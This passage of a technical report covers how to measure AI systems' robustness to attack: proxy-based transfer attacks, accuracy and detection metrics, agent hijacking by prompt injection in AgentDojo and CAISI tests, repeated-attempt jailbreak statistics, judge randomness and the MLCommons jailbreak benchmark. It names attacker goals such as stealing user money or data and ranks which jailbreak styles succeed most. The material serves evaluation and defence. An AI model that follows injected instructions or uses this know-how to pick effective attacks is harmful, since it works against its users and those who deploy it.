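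*SoK: Robustness in Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) found that several jailbreak methods succeeded more often on the target models than on the proxy models used to construct the prompts. A low success rate on the proxy therefore doesn't justify skipping the test on the target.

All these rates go out of date quickly. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, the prompt-injection competition is now held repeatedly, with the latest listed round in August 2026.

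### Why a failed transfer proves little

A successful transfer attack shows that the target has a weakness, provided that the target handled the original input correctly and the attack stayed within its limits. If the attack fails, the target may be robust, but the proxy may also have been too different from the target, or the attack too closely fitted to the proxy. A tester who tried only the iterated attack in the table above would have seen ViT withstand it on 92.5% of images, but OPS, using the same proxy and the same limit on pixel changes, fooled ViT on 90.6%.

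*Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018) warns about a common shortcut, in which researchers test a defended model with attacks they prepared on the undefended one. The defended model may look robust merely because its weaknesses are different from those of the undefended model.

When attacks built on proxy models fail against the target, a control can help the tester interpret the result. The tester runs the same attacks on a few other models that do the same task as the target but have no special defenses. If the attacks fool those models 60% of the time and the target 5% of the time, the target is probably harder to attack from these proxies. If they fool all of the models about 5% of the time, the attacks were probably too weak to measure the target's resistance.

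### How to choose proxies

The access statement limits which proxies the tester can fairly use. A tester imitating an outsider should not train a proxy on the supplier's private data, or on the target's outputs if the outsider can't query it. Within those limits, the tester should use several proxies, ranging from a poor match for the target to the best match the attacker could plausibly build.

For example, testers might try four proxies against a face matcher at an airport gate, with these invented results:

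| Proxy | Data | Cost of building it | Transfer rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public face model, unchanged | None gathered | 1 day | 12% |
| New model of a different design | 50,000 public photographs | 2 weeks, $3,000 | 31% |
| New model of the gate's own design | The same photographs | 2 weeks, $3,000 and a leaked manual | 44% |
| All three together | The same photographs | 4 weeks, $6,000 and the manual | 58% |

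The full table shows that an attacker with a month's work and a leaked manual would get past the gate more than half the time. The first row alone would have made the gate look fairly safe. The 13-point gap between the second and third proxies also suggests that the manual is worth protecting, though the testers should train both proxies more than once before trusting that gap.

The photographs should resemble those the attacker could obtain. The attacker may have only social media pictures, while the gate's supplier trained on passport photographs. The briefing's experiment split one dataset between proxy and target, which is a reasonable first test but leaves out this difference.

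Recording the resources an attack used lets an owner judge which adversaries could carry it out. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) sets no advance limit on the red team's computing resources, but the agency plans to count them when it measures the team's effectiveness. The record should also include staff time, data and any inside knowledge.

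The testers found that the fourth proxy worked best, but an attacker who can't query the gate would have to choose a proxy without knowing that. The testers should therefore report every rate and name the proxy they had expected to do best, though a cautious owner can plan for 58%.

### When the tester lacks the real system

If a supplier refuses to hand over its system, or the system is too secret or too expensive to attack, the tester needs a stand-in. DARPA told prospective SABER teams that the government might provide a "surrogate system" for their preparations, but that they should be ready to use their own.

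Many papers also call an attacker's proxy a "surrogate", so proxies and stand-ins are easy to confuse. A proxy should be only as good as the attacker could make it, while a stand-in should be as close to the real system as the tester can get, including the camera, the preprocessing and the alarm threshold. An assessment may need both. In the face-recognition experiment, DenseNet121 was the proxy and ResNet50 stood in for a deployed model. The experiment proved a weakness in that ResNet50 model, but it didn't establish whether any particular face matcher in service has the same weakness.

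Attack results on a proxy may not carry over to the target, even if the two models are equally accurate on ordinary inputs. Demontis and colleagues compared classifiers with similar accuracy but different complexity and found that the complex ones were more vulnerable to attack. Results can also differ between models with the same brand name. Dziemian and colleagues' attacks succeeded 45% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro but only 16% of the time on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. A model's settings can matter too. The success rate for Kimi K2 was 35% without its step-by-step reasoning mode and 30% with it.

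To get better evidence that the stand-in resembles the real system, the tester can first ask the supplier to confirm in writing which model, version, preprocessing and settings the two share. The tester can then check whether both make the same mistakes on the same difficult inputs, which is a stricter test than checking whether their accuracy is similar.

The most convincing evidence comes from running some of the attacks on the real system, even if the supplier allows only one supervised day. The sample should include attacks that failed on the stand-in as well as attacks that succeeded. Suppose the tester brings 40 of each. If 34 of the successful attacks and 3 of the failed ones work on the real system, the stand-in is a good guide for attacks of that kind. If 12 and 10 work, respectively, the stand-in predicts almost nothing, and the tester should report the 80 trials on the real system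 without claiming that the stand-in's results apply to it.

Without such a trial, the results apply only to the stand-in. A weakness in the stand-in is a good reason to ask the supplier for access to the real model, though access is still worth requesting if the tests find none. The tester also needs to repeat the comparison whenever the supplier updates the model, because the stand-in won't change with it.

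## Measuring the loss of performance

After the attacks, the tester has two sets of outputs, one for the original inputs and one for the altered ones. Testers can calculate the loss of performance from these outputs in several ways. The results can differ a lot, and the choice of method can even change which of two systems appears to have withstood the attack better.

### Accuracy before and after an attack

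HEART is an open-source library for testing AI models under attack. It extends the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, which Bastian demonstrated. HEART's *Evaluation Metrics* distinguishes three measures for a classifier:

- **Clean accuracy** is the share of all inputs that the model gets right when nobody attacks.
- **Robust accuracy** is the share of all inputs that it gets right under attack.
- **Adversarial accuracy** leaves out the inputs that the model got wrong to begin with. It is the share of the remaining inputs that the model still gets right under attack.

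*Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (Dong, Fu et al., 2019) also defines an **attack success rate**. If the attacker will accept any wrong answer, this is the share of initially correct inputs that the attack turns into errors. Adversarial accuracy and this rate therefore always add up to 100%.

Suppose a model classifies 900 of 1,000 images correctly without an attack and 450 correctly under attack, and all 450 are among the original 900. Clean accuracy is 90%, robust accuracy is 450/1,000 = 45%, and adversarial accuracy is 450/900 = 50%. The attack success rate is also 50%, because the attack caused errors on the other 450 of the 900. Dividing all 550 errors by 1,000 would give 55%, but, as with transfer rates, this would count errors the attack did not cause, in this case the 100 images the model already got wrong. These percentages all describe the same test, so a report that gives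 one without its denominator is ambiguous.

The 450 correct images may not all come from the original 900, because the model sometimes gets an altered image right by luck after getting the original wrong. If 30 of the 450 were wrong before the attack, the model still gets only 420 of the original 900 right. Adversarial accuracy is then 46.7%, while robust accuracy is still 45%. HEART's code counts an image towards adversarial accuracy only if the model got it right both before and after the attack. A real attacker would have left those 30 images alone, since the model already got them wrong. A worst-case robust accuracy should therefore count them as errors, which gives 42%.

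The denominator changes again when the attacker wants a particular wrong answer. Dong and colleagues then divide by all the inputs, including those the model got wrong before the attack. If the model gives 90 of the 1,000 images the attacker's chosen label, the success rate is 9%. The model may have given some of those 90 that label even before the attack.

### When the measures disagree

Suppose an attack reduces system A's accuracy from 95% to 60% and system B's from 80% to 56%.

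| Measure | System A | System B | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 95% | 80% | How often is the system right when nobody attacks? |
| Robust accuracy | 60% | 56% | How often is it right when every input is under attack? |
| Absolute loss | 35 points | 24 points | How many correct answers per 100 inputs does the attack cost? |
| Relative loss | 37% | 30% | What share of its correct answers does the attack cost? |

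A has the higher accuracy under attack, but B loses less in both absolute and relative terms. An owner who wants as many correct answers as possible should choose A. If a share $q$ of inputs is under attack, A's accuracy is $95 - 35q$ and B's is $80 - 24q$, so A is more accurate for every $q$ from 0 to 1.

The loss matters more to an owner who has planned around normal performance. Under attack, A's errors rise from 5 to 40 per 100 inputs, while B's rise from 20 to 44. A team just large enough to correct A's usual errors could not keep up. The absolute loss is also a rough upper limit on what a defence could recover, which helps in deciding how much to spend on one.

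Loss should never stand alone, though. A model that answers "vehicle" whatever the image loses nothing to an evasion attack, and it is useless.

### Performance against attack budget

The figures so far describe an attack of one strength. Testers learn more by plotting performance against the attack budget. For each input $x$ in a test set $\mathcal{D}$, let $d(x)$ be the size of the smallest change that makes the model wrong, with $d(x) = 0$ if it is already wrong. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, write the accuracy that remains at budget $\varepsilon$ as

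$$\rho(\varepsilon) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|} \sum_{x \in \mathcal{D}} \mathbb{I}[d(x) > \varepsilon]$$

where $\mathbb{I}$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. For example, take five images for which the smallest successful changes are 0, 2, 3, 5 and 10 brightness levels. Accuracy is 80% with no attack, 60% at a budget of 2, 40% at a budget of 4 and zero at 10.

The budget at which accuracy reaches zero is the curve's break point. It depends entirely on the hardest image to attack, so one unusual image can move it a long way. The area under the curve uses every image:

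$$\int_0^{\varepsilon_{\max}} \rho(\varepsilon)\, d\varepsilon = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|} \sum_{x \in \mathcal{D}} d(x)$$

Here $\varepsilon_{\max}$ is the break point. The area equals the average size of the smallest successful change for each image, which is 4 brightness levels in the example. Carlini and colleagues consider the mean or median of these sizes the most useful single number when the attack has no size limit. The median is less sensitive to a few images that need unusually large changes.

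The area gives every budget the same weight, which is a weakness in a summary. A model may gain most of its area at budgets so large that any guard would notice the change. A tester can avoid this by measuring the area only up to the largest change the attacker could plausibly make.

Comparing two models at a single point on the curve can be misleading because their curves may cross. Dong and colleagues compared PGD-AT and TRADES, two models trained on adversarial examples. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, TRADES was more accurate when the attacker could change each pixel by up to 0.05, but PGD-AT was more accurate when the limit was 0.15. Scionis and colleagues tested 20 defended models on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images. When they varied the limit on the overall size of the change, 17 of the models moved at least five places in the ranking.

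Researchers often have no good reason for the budget they choose. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) finds no rigorous justification for the common limit of 0.03 per pixel. The usual argument, that such a small change cannot alter the correct answer, would justify other limits equally well.

Scionis and colleagues propose ranking models by area instead. They divide each model's area by that of an imaginary model that matches the best result any compared model achieves on each image. The ranking no longer depends on one budget, but a model's score can fall when a stronger competitor joins the comparison. Two models whose curves cross can have the same area, so a report should include the curves.

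The horizontal axis can show the attacker's effort instead of the size of the change. Dong and colleagues plot accuracy against the number of search steps or queries. If one model falls to zero accuracy after 10 steps and another after 100, both have a worst-case accuracy of zero, but the second takes more effort to defeat.

The share of inputs that survive a short attack is a poor guide to how many more will fail under a longer one. *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation* (2026) compares 42 encoders, which are networks that turn an input into a list of numbers. The share of inputs that survived a 10-step attack had almost no rank correlation (−0.006) with how much further survival fell when the attack ran for 200 steps. A measure of how much the short attack had reduced the correct answer's lead over the other answers predicted the further fall much better, with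 a correlation of 0.81. A tester who can run only short attacks should therefore record how close each input came to failing.

### Detectors, copied models and leaked records

Accuracy is a suitable metric for a classifier that gives one answer for each input. Kratkiewicz and colleagues argued that no universal metric would suffice for AI risk, and the attacks in a counter-AI assessment support their argument.

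An object detector draws boxes around the things it finds and gives each box a label and a confidence score. Testers usually summarize its performance with mean average precision (mAP). A box counts as correct if it has the right label and overlaps a real object's box enough, often by at least half of the total area the two boxes cover together. As the tester lowers the confidence threshold, the detector finds more real objects but usually makes more mistakes. Average precision is the area under the resulting curve of precision against recall, and mAP is its average over all object types.

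HEART recommends separate measures for objects that disappear from the detector's output, objects it invents and objects it mislabels. One reason is that mAP can hide a large number of invented objects. Suppose a detector finds 90 of 100 vehicles with high confidence and makes no false detections, for an average precision of about 0.9. An attack then adds 500 phantom vehicles, all with lower confidence than the real ones. Average precision stays at about 0.9 because the phantoms rank below all 90 real vehicles. But if the system displays every box, its users see 590 vehicles, of which only about 15% are real. HEART's *Glossary* also describes attacks on availability, which make a detector predict so many objects that processing slows down or runs out of resources.

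Many security tools give each item a score and raise an alarm above a threshold. Their users can tolerate only so many false alarms, so the tester should set an acceptable false-alarm rate before measuring detection. Suppose a malware filter checks a million harmless files a day. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, it raises 1,000 false alarms a day and detects 95% of malware. With the threshold unchanged, an attack cuts detection to 40%. Lowering the threshold could restore detection to 90%, but perhaps with 50,000 false alarms a day, too many for any team to investigate. The useful result is therefore the 40% detection rate at the original threshold. If the attacker can also alter harmless files to set off alarms, the tester should measure how far the false-alarm rate rises.

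For extraction, the tester should measure how often the copy agrees with the original, because the copy's accuracy doesn't determine this. If an original is right 90% of the time and its copy 88%, the two could agree on anything from 78% to 98% of inputs, depending on whether they make the same mistakes. High agreement can also be trivial. If 99% of network traffic is harmless, a "copy" that always outputs "harmless" may agree with a good detector about 99% of the time, so the tester should report agreement separately for each kind of answer. The tester should also show how agreement grows with the number of queries.

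For membership inference, the tester should fix the false-positive rate in advance, for example at 0.1%, and compare the share of members the attack identifies with the 0.1% that random guessing would identify. An attack that identifies 2% of members does 20 times better than guessing.

### Agents that use tools

An attack on an AI agent can stop the agent from doing its job, make it work for the attacker, or both. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) measures these effects separately. It contains 97 user tasks in four simulated settings: an office workspace, the messaging service Slack, a travel agency and a bank. Each task is paired with every attacker's goal in the same setting, such as sending the user's money to a stranger, for a total of 629 test cases. All the attacks are prompt injections.

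*Benign utility* is the share of user tasks the agent completes when there is no attack. *Utility under attack* is the share of the 629 cases in which the agent completes the user's task without harmful side effects. *Targeted attack success* is the share of those cases in which the attacker achieves their goal. Ordinary code scores each result by checking the agent's answer and the state of the simulated accounts and files. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model as the judge because an injected instruction could hijack it too.

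Measuring only targeted success can make a weak agent look safe. Debenedetti and colleagues found that more capable models tended to be easier to attack, probably because weaker ones often failed at the attacker's task even after following the injected instructions. In *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* (2025), a small Llama model carried out the attacker's goal in only 4.2% of cases on AgentDojo's easiest tasks, but it also completed the user's task in only 24.9% of them.

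Agents have become much better at the user tasks. In 2024, every model that Debenedetti and colleagues tested completed less than 66% of them even without an attack, whereas *AutoDojo* (2026) reports 89.5% for DeepSeek-v4-Pro. But a protective filter can bring a strong agent's completion rate back down. In *CT0* (2026), an agent with one guard let 4 of 64 attacks succeed and completed 13 of 32 benign tasks. With another guard, it let 2 attacks succeed and completed 22 tasks. The two guards look similar if the tester reports only attack success.

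An agent can also appear resistant to attack because it fails to act. *Render Before Reading* (2026) reports no successful attacks on Claude Haiku 4.5 under a default prompt, but the agent had often put off financial actions because the instructions were incomplete. The researchers therefore used a prompt telling it that it had enough information to act. A tester who finds a success rate of zero should read some of the agent's logs before concluding that it resisted the attacks.

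Results also depend on how an attack's success is defined. One of AgentDojo's attacks tries to make the agent book the most expensive hotel in Paris and email the user's personal information to the attacker. It never succeeded against GPT-4o, partly because the agent often did only one of the two. An attempt that leaked the data without booking the hotel would therefore count as a failure, despite the harm to the user. *Render Before Reading* reports both a strict measure, which requires the complete goal, and a relaxed one, which also counts attempts.

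Subtracting utility under attack from benign utility can mislead, because the two measures weight the tasks differently. Banking accounts for 16 of the 97 user tasks (16%), but each is paired with nine attacker's goals, so it accounts for 144 of the 629 attack cases (23%). If an agent could do only the banking tasks and no attack affected it, its utility would appear to rise from 16% to 23% under attack. The remedy is to repeat each task without an attack as many times as it appears with one, as *Render Before Reading* does.

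Small differences in utility may mean little. *Threat-Preserving Representation Sensitivity in Agent-Security Benchmarks* (2026) reports an experiment that changed only a tool's name. Benign utility fell by 5.4 points on tasks that needed the tool and rose by 5.2 points on tasks that did not. The researchers call the effect suggestive, but it is a reason not to give much weight to a five-point gap between two agents.

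### Recovery over time

None of these measures shows resilience in the narrow sense, which is recovery after an attack. Ligo, Kott and Linkov (2021), in *How to Measure Cyber Resilience of an Autonomous Agent*, describe the common approach of plotting a system's functionality over time and taking the area under the curve. It is often easier to read the area that the attack removes:

$$\text{Loss} = \int_0^T \big(P_0 - P(t)\big)\, dt$$

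where $P_0$ is normal performance, $P(t)$ is performance at time $t$ after the attack starts and $T$ is the length of the test. The depth of the curve is the largest drop, and its duration is the time until performance returns to an acceptable level.

These measures can rank systems differently. Of the two vehicle detectors compared near the start of the report, the first drops from 90% to 80% for three weeks, so its depth is 10 points and its loss is $10 \times 21 = 210$ point-days. The second drops to 40% for one minute before a human operator takes over. Suppose the operator finds 75% of vehicles for two days while engineers repair the model. The depth is 50 points, but the loss is only about $15 \times 2 = 30$ point-days, since the minute at 40% adds almost nothing. The second detector is therefore better by area but worse by depth. If one missed vehicle during that minute could be fatal,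 the owner should give more weight to depth.

Knowing when someone noticed the attack and when they responded helps the owner decide what to improve. After a three-week outage, the owner needs better monitoring if nobody noticed for 20 days, but faster retraining if the alarm went off on the first day.

Ligo and colleagues point out that the area depends on both the system's resilience and the strength of the attack. The same system scores worse after a longer or more intense attack, so comparisons require the same attack on each system. Ligo and colleagues suggest replacing time on the horizontal axis with the attacker's cumulative effort. This makes it easier to compare systems at equal effort but harder to measure recovery, because effort stops increasing when the attacker stops, and any later recovery takes up no width on the graph. They recognise that periods without effort need a special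 definition. A simpler solution is to keep time on the axis and repeat the test at several levels of effort.

Cadet, Boboila and colleagues (2025), in *Quantitative Resilience Modeling for Autonomous Cyber Defense*, worked out a measure for a simulated office network in which one software agent attacks and another defends. For a window of time $\Delta t$, they calculate the drop in resilience as

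$$\Delta R = \sum_i w_i \sum_j \Big(\sum_{t \in \Delta t} N_j(t)\Big)\, \text{cost}(i,j)$$

Here $N_j(t)$ is 1 if the attacker disrupts server $j$ at step $t$ and 0 otherwise. The cost is the harm the disruption does to goal $i$, such as keeping data confidential or keeping a service available, and the weight $w_i$ is how much the owner cares about that goal. Dividing by the largest possible drop gives a score from 0 to 1 that can be compared between networks. The score is only as reliable as the costs and weights, so the owner should set them before seeing any results.

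The length of the window also matters. Suppose one defender suffers 20 disruptions in the first 30 steps of a 100-step test and none afterwards, while another suffers 20 spread evenly over the test. If all the disruptions are equally harmful, a single 100-step window gives both defenders the same score and hides the first one's recovery. One-step windows are too noisy to show a trend. Cadet and colleagues found that a window one tenth the length of the test worked well for a first look.

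Recovery may also be incomplete. Kratkiewicz and colleagues suggest that recovering from an evasion attack may involve adversarial training, or further training on adversarial examples. Dong and colleagues found that this usually lowers accuracy on unaltered images. In their tests, models trained with PGD-AT and TRADES were 87.3% and 84.9% accurate on these images, compared with 92.6% for an ordinary model. If a detector that used to find 90% of vehicles finds 85% after retraining, each day of use adds five point-days to the loss. The tester should therefore report the level at which performance settled and how long measurements continued, as well as the area.

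## Sample sizes, repeated attempts and errors in judging

Suppose a tester tries 300 attacks on a system and none of them works. The measured attack success rate is zero, but the true rate may be higher. If each attack had a 1% chance of success, all 300 would fail with probability $0.99^{300}$, or about 5%. No successes in 300 independent trials therefore still allow a true rate of about 1%. At the usual 95% confidence, the highest rate compatible with no successes in $n$ trials is

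$$1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

A tester who wants to claim that fewer than one attack in 1,000 works needs about 3,000 trials without a single success.

When some attacks do succeed, the tester can use the Wilson interval, which remains reliable for rates close to 0% or 100%. For a measured rate $\hat{p}$ in $n$ trials, its ends are

$$\frac{\hat{p} + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

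with $z = 1.96$ for 95% confidence. Ten successes in 200 trials give a rate of 5% and an interval from 2.7% to 9.0%.

Comparing two systems takes more data than most people expect. If attacks succeed in 10% of 200 trials on one system and 15% of 200 trials on another, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about −1.5 to 11.5 points, so the two may be equally robust. A tester would need about 680 trials on each system for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between 10% and 15%.

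All these figures assume independent trials. Suppose the 300 failed attacks were really 30 prompts, each sent ten times. If the ten repeats of a prompt always have the same outcome, the tester has only 30 independent results, and the upper limit is 9.5% instead of 1%. Real repeats usually fall somewhere in between. One remedy is the bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by redrawing the data at random many times. The tester should redraw whole prompts, with all their repeats, instead of single responses. (This doesn't help when every result is a failure, because every redrawn sample is then the same.)

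### Repeated attempts

An attacker who needs only one success can keep trying. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in $K$ attempts is

$$1 - (1-p)^K$$

An attack that works 5% of the time has about a 92% chance ($1 - 0.95^{50}$) of succeeding at least once in 50 attempts, so whether a 5% success rate is tolerable depends on how many attempts the attacker can make before somebody stops them.

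In January 2025, the US AI Safety Institute, since renamed CAISI, published *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, which describes tests with repeated attempts on an agent running on the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the AgentDojo environments. The institute's staff fixed bugs in AgentDojo and added tests for three kinds of harm: running a malicious program, stealing data in bulk and sending personalised phishing emails.

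The first finding was that the strongest existing attack hijacked the agent 11% of the time, while the best of the new attacks, which the staff developed for this particular model with red-teamers from the UK AI Security Institute, succeeded 81% of the time. They developed the attacks on one random set of user tasks and measured them on another. Using new tasks for the measurement removes the bias that comes from picking the best of many attacks, since the top score may be partly luck. If 20 attacks each have a true success rate of 10% and a tester tries each on 20 tasks, at least one will more likely than not score 25% or higher. The new attacks were written for the office workspace but also worked in AgentDojo's other three settings.

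The team then took five malicious tasks and attempted each attack 25 times. The average success rate rose from 57% with one attempt to 80% with 25, a big increase but far less than the formula predicts. If every attempt were independent and had a 57% chance of success, the attacker would fail 25 times in a row less than once in a billion.

The formula fails here because tasks with very different success rates can average 57%. Suppose the five tasks had single-attempt success rates of 100%, 95%, 80%, 10% and 0%, which average 57%. After 25 independent attempts, success would be practically certain on the first three tasks, while the rate would reach 93% on the fourth and stay at zero on the fifth, for an average of 79%. CAISI did find large differences between tasks. Its five tasks also ranged from sending a harmless email to stealing and deleting files and demanding a ransom, so the average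 is a poor measure of expected harm.

Putting an average rate into the formula always overstates the result when the underlying rates differ. If half of all requests have a 10% success rate and the other half have zero, the average is 5%, and the formula gives 92% after 50 attempts. The true figure is just under 50%, because requests in the second half never succeed.

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, handle this by assuming that success rates vary between requests according to a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves on the range from 0 to 1 with two parameters, $\alpha$ and $\beta$. For large $N$, the share of requests on which at least one of $N$ attempts succeeds is then approximately

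$$1 - \frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{\Gamma(\beta)}\, N^{-\alpha}$$

where $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. A small $\alpha$ means that many requests have success rates close to zero, so the curve climbs slowly. With $\alpha = 0.4$ and $\beta = 4$, values from one of the paper's simulations, a single attempt succeeds 9% of the time, 100 attempts succeed on about 74% of requests and 1,000 attempts on about 89%. A uniform rate of 9% would give over 99.9% after only 100 attempts.

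A tester can use this method to estimate the result of 1,000 attempts per request from only 100. In the experiments, its average error was under two percentage points, compared with 12 for a simpler baseline. The estimate holds only for the tested mix of requests, attack, model and judge.

Which attack does better can also depend on the number of attempts allowed. Against GPT-4.1-mini, Feng and colleagues found that random edits to the text did worse than the ADV-LLM method with one attempt but better with 15. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, found a larger reversal on the small model Vicuna-7B. A rewriting attack allowed up to 25 responses per request succeeded on 64% of requests, while a fictional-scenario attack allowed one response succeeded on 32%. When both were allowed five, the rewriting attack fell to 16% and the fictional-scenario attack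 rose to 66%. The new limit also cut the rewriting attack from five parallel searches to one, so the number of responses may not explain the whole reversal.

Attempts can depend on each other for other reasons. An attacker who learns from each refusal does better than the formula predicts. An attacker does worse than it predicts if the defender blocks their account after three suspicious prompts, or if they repeat a prompt to a system that always gives the same answer. The tester should therefore simulate the whole sequence of attempts, including the blocks, and plot success against the number of attempts instead of calculating it from a single-attempt rate.

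### How a zero turns into 50%

Nguyen and colleagues also tested repetition without any attack. They sent 50 unmodified harmful requests to Llama 2-7B at the default randomness setting of a popular program for running models. With a single response per request, none of their three judging methods counted a success. When they collected 100 responses per request, the strictest method, a language model that checked whether answers were specific and convincing, counted successes on half of the requests.

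The two results are compatible. If every request had the same success rate of 0.7% per response, about half of the requests would succeed at least once in 100 tries each. A test with one response to each of 50 requests would then produce no successes about 71% of the time.

Part of the increase may come from the judge's errors, though, because more attempts give it more chances to flag a safe response by mistake. A judge that wrongly flags 2% of safe responses has an 87% chance of flagging at least one in 100, assuming independent errors. The simplest judge in the study, which only looked for refusal phrases, counted successes on all 50 requests, and some of the responses it accepted were incoherent. One of the researchers read the responses and estimated the rate at roughly 42%, using informal criteria. Repeated attempts therefore seem likely to produce real failures, but the 50% figure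 is not a precise measurement of their rate.

### Randomness in the judge

In many jailbreak tests, another language model judges whether a response is harmful, and its verdicts on the same response can vary. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) studied this variation in *The Great Pretender*, using four attacks, five open-weight models and two judges from Meta's Llama Guard family. They proposed counting a jailbreak as successful only if all $k$ separate verdicts from the judge are "harmful".

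Raising $k$ from 1 to 10 lowered the success rate by 12 to 24 points. For an attack called PAIR, it fell from 96% to 80%. But when the researchers set the judge's temperature, which controls its randomness, to zero, the rate was the same for ten verdicts as for one. As they point out, the whole decline came from the judge. Raising the judge's temperature from 0 to 1 cut the ten-verdict rate of another attack, Crescendo, from 86% to 32%, although neither the attack nor the target had changed. (The paper's introduction describes this 54-point change as an inflation of the success rate, but its results show a fall.)

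The data from Monteuuis and colleagues don't establish their conclusion that single verdicts exaggerate success. A response that the judge calls harmful 90% of the time will get ten such verdicts in a row only 35% of the time, and it may well be harmful. Requiring ten out of ten therefore reduces false positives but increases false negatives. Setting the temperature to zero makes a judge more consistent but not more accurate, since it can repeat the same mistake every time. The experiment is good evidence that success rates are not comparable unless testers report the judge's temperature and the number of verdicts.

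Rerunning the attacks with different random seeds, the numbers that start a computer's random choices, changed most success rates by up to 20 percentage points and changed the rate for one combination of attack and judge by 50. The main text attributes some of this variation to using only ten prompts, since each prompt then accounts for ten points. The appendix, however, calculates its confidence intervals from 1,000 prompts with five seeds each. The difference matters because, at a success rate of 50%, 50 runs give an interval from 37% to 63%, while 5,000 runs give one from 49% to 51%. Both intervals assume that runs on the same prompt are independent.

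Even a temperature of zero may not remove all randomness. When the researchers sent harmless prompts ten times each to two commercial models at that setting, repeated answers were identical 98.5% of the time for Claude Haiku 4.5 but only 58.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

### The MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark

Sampling error, single attempts and judge error all affect *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026), a large benchmark released in October 2026 by MLCommons, an AI benchmarking consortium. It tested eight open-weight models. Three were "accessible", with up to 31 billion parameters (Gemma 3N E4B, LFM2-24B and Qwen 2.5 7B), and five were "large" (DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Gemma 4 31B, GPT-OSS 120B, Kimi K2.6 and MiniMax M2.7). The team chose models by download counts, with at most one per vendor in each size class, which prevents a tester from picking convenient targets.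 Two other models dropped out when the hosting service changed its catalogue.

The benchmark has 264 seed prompts, 24 for each of 11 hazards such as violent crimes, hate and privacy. Each model answered every seed prompt both unaltered and altered by jailbreak attacks. The team implemented 12 attacks but left one out of the analysis because the judge could not handle it. Every attack was a single message from someone with black-box access, so the results don't cover long conversations or agents.

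An ensemble of language models judged each response on two scales from 0 to 2. One measured how far the response treated the harmful behaviour as acceptable, and the other how much practical help it gave. For nine hazards, a 2 on either scale made the response "violating". For privacy and sexual content, only the practical help scale counted.

The main measure is the Resilience Gap:

$$\text{RG} = \text{NVR}_{\text{baseline}} - \text{NVR}_{\text{attack}}$$

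where NVR is the share of responses that are not violating. In this report's terms it measures robustness, since it has nothing to do with recovery. Using the same seeds in both conditions is a good design, because a harder set of topics can't masquerade as the effect of the attacks.

Each model also gets a grade. The team divides the model's rate of violating responses, $S$, by the rate of a reference system:

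$$S^* = \frac{S}{S_{\text{ref}}}$$

A model is Very Good if $S^*$ is at most 0.5, Good up to 1.5, Fair from 1.5 and Poor from 3. It is Excellent only if $S$ itself is at most 0.1%. The reference is the accessible model with the second-best result on plain prompts, which is the middle one when there are three accessible models.

The paper's wording is not entirely clear on whether $S_{\text{ref}}$ under attack is the reference model's violation rate on plain prompts or its rate under attack. If those rates are 10% and 30%, a model with 12% violating responses under attack has $S^* = 1.2$ and is rated Good under the first reading, but has $S^* = 0.4$ and is rated Very Good under the second.

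The Excellent grade requires more precision than the baseline test can provide. Each model answered 264 plain prompts, so one violating response already gives it a violation rate of 0.4%. A model with none would qualify, but its true rate could still be as high as 1.1%.

### What the benchmark found

Across all models, the share of violating responses rose from 11.08% on plain prompts to 18.65% under attack, a Resilience Gap of 7.57 points. The accessible models had an average gap of about 21 points. If each model has equal weight, the five large models must have had an average gap slightly below zero, so the overall 7.57 isn't typical of either group.

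Three large models, Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6, had negative gaps, meaning they produced fewer violating responses under attack than on plain prompts. GPT-OSS 120B had a small positive gap of 3.3 points. Maple and colleagues offer several explanations for the negative gaps but can't tell which are correct. The models may have recognised the jailbreaks and refused them, or failed to understand the altered prompts. The judge may also have failed to decode some of the responses. Chance could explain a small negative gap too, because the 95% interval for one model's baseline rate extends nearly four points on each side of the estimate.

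An attacker would be no worse off when the gap is negative, because anyone can send the plain prompt instead or use only the attacks that work. Role-play and template attacks produced violating responses 35.7% of the time, and attacks that wrap the request in a structured format did so 32.8% of the time. The rates for encoding tricks and several other categories were between 12.0% and 14.9%. If one of the eleven attacks always succeeded against a model and the other ten always failed, the average success rate would be only 9%. For a deployed system with a determined adversary, the success rate of the best attack, or of trying all eleven in succession, would be more useful than the average.

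One of the tested models had also helped to build an attack. The benchmark's rules exclude such models, but one attack used Qwen 2.5 7B to write its prompts, and the team noticed only after the test. They kept both and calculated the largest possible effect. If the model's rate under attack is $R$ and the affected attack makes up one eleventh of the responses, removing that attack could lower the rate by at most

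$$R - \frac{11R - 1}{10} = \frac{1-R}{10}$$

For a rate of 30%, this is seven percentage points. The team says the change would not alter Qwen's grade. The bound is correct for that one attack, but the team also used Qwen and two other models to compare versions of the attacks and kept the most successful. This selection may have raised the measured success of all the attacks against Qwen, and the bound doesn't cover that effect. Since the team tested only three accessible models, any bias in Qwen's result also affects their average.

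The results for individual hazards are based on small numbers. Each hazard has 192 baseline responses, from 24 seeds and eight models, and all 11 published baseline rates correspond to whole numbers of responses out of 192. For example, the 1.56% rate for violent crimes is 3 out of 192. The 11 counts add up to 234 out of 2,112, which matches the overall rate of 11.08%.

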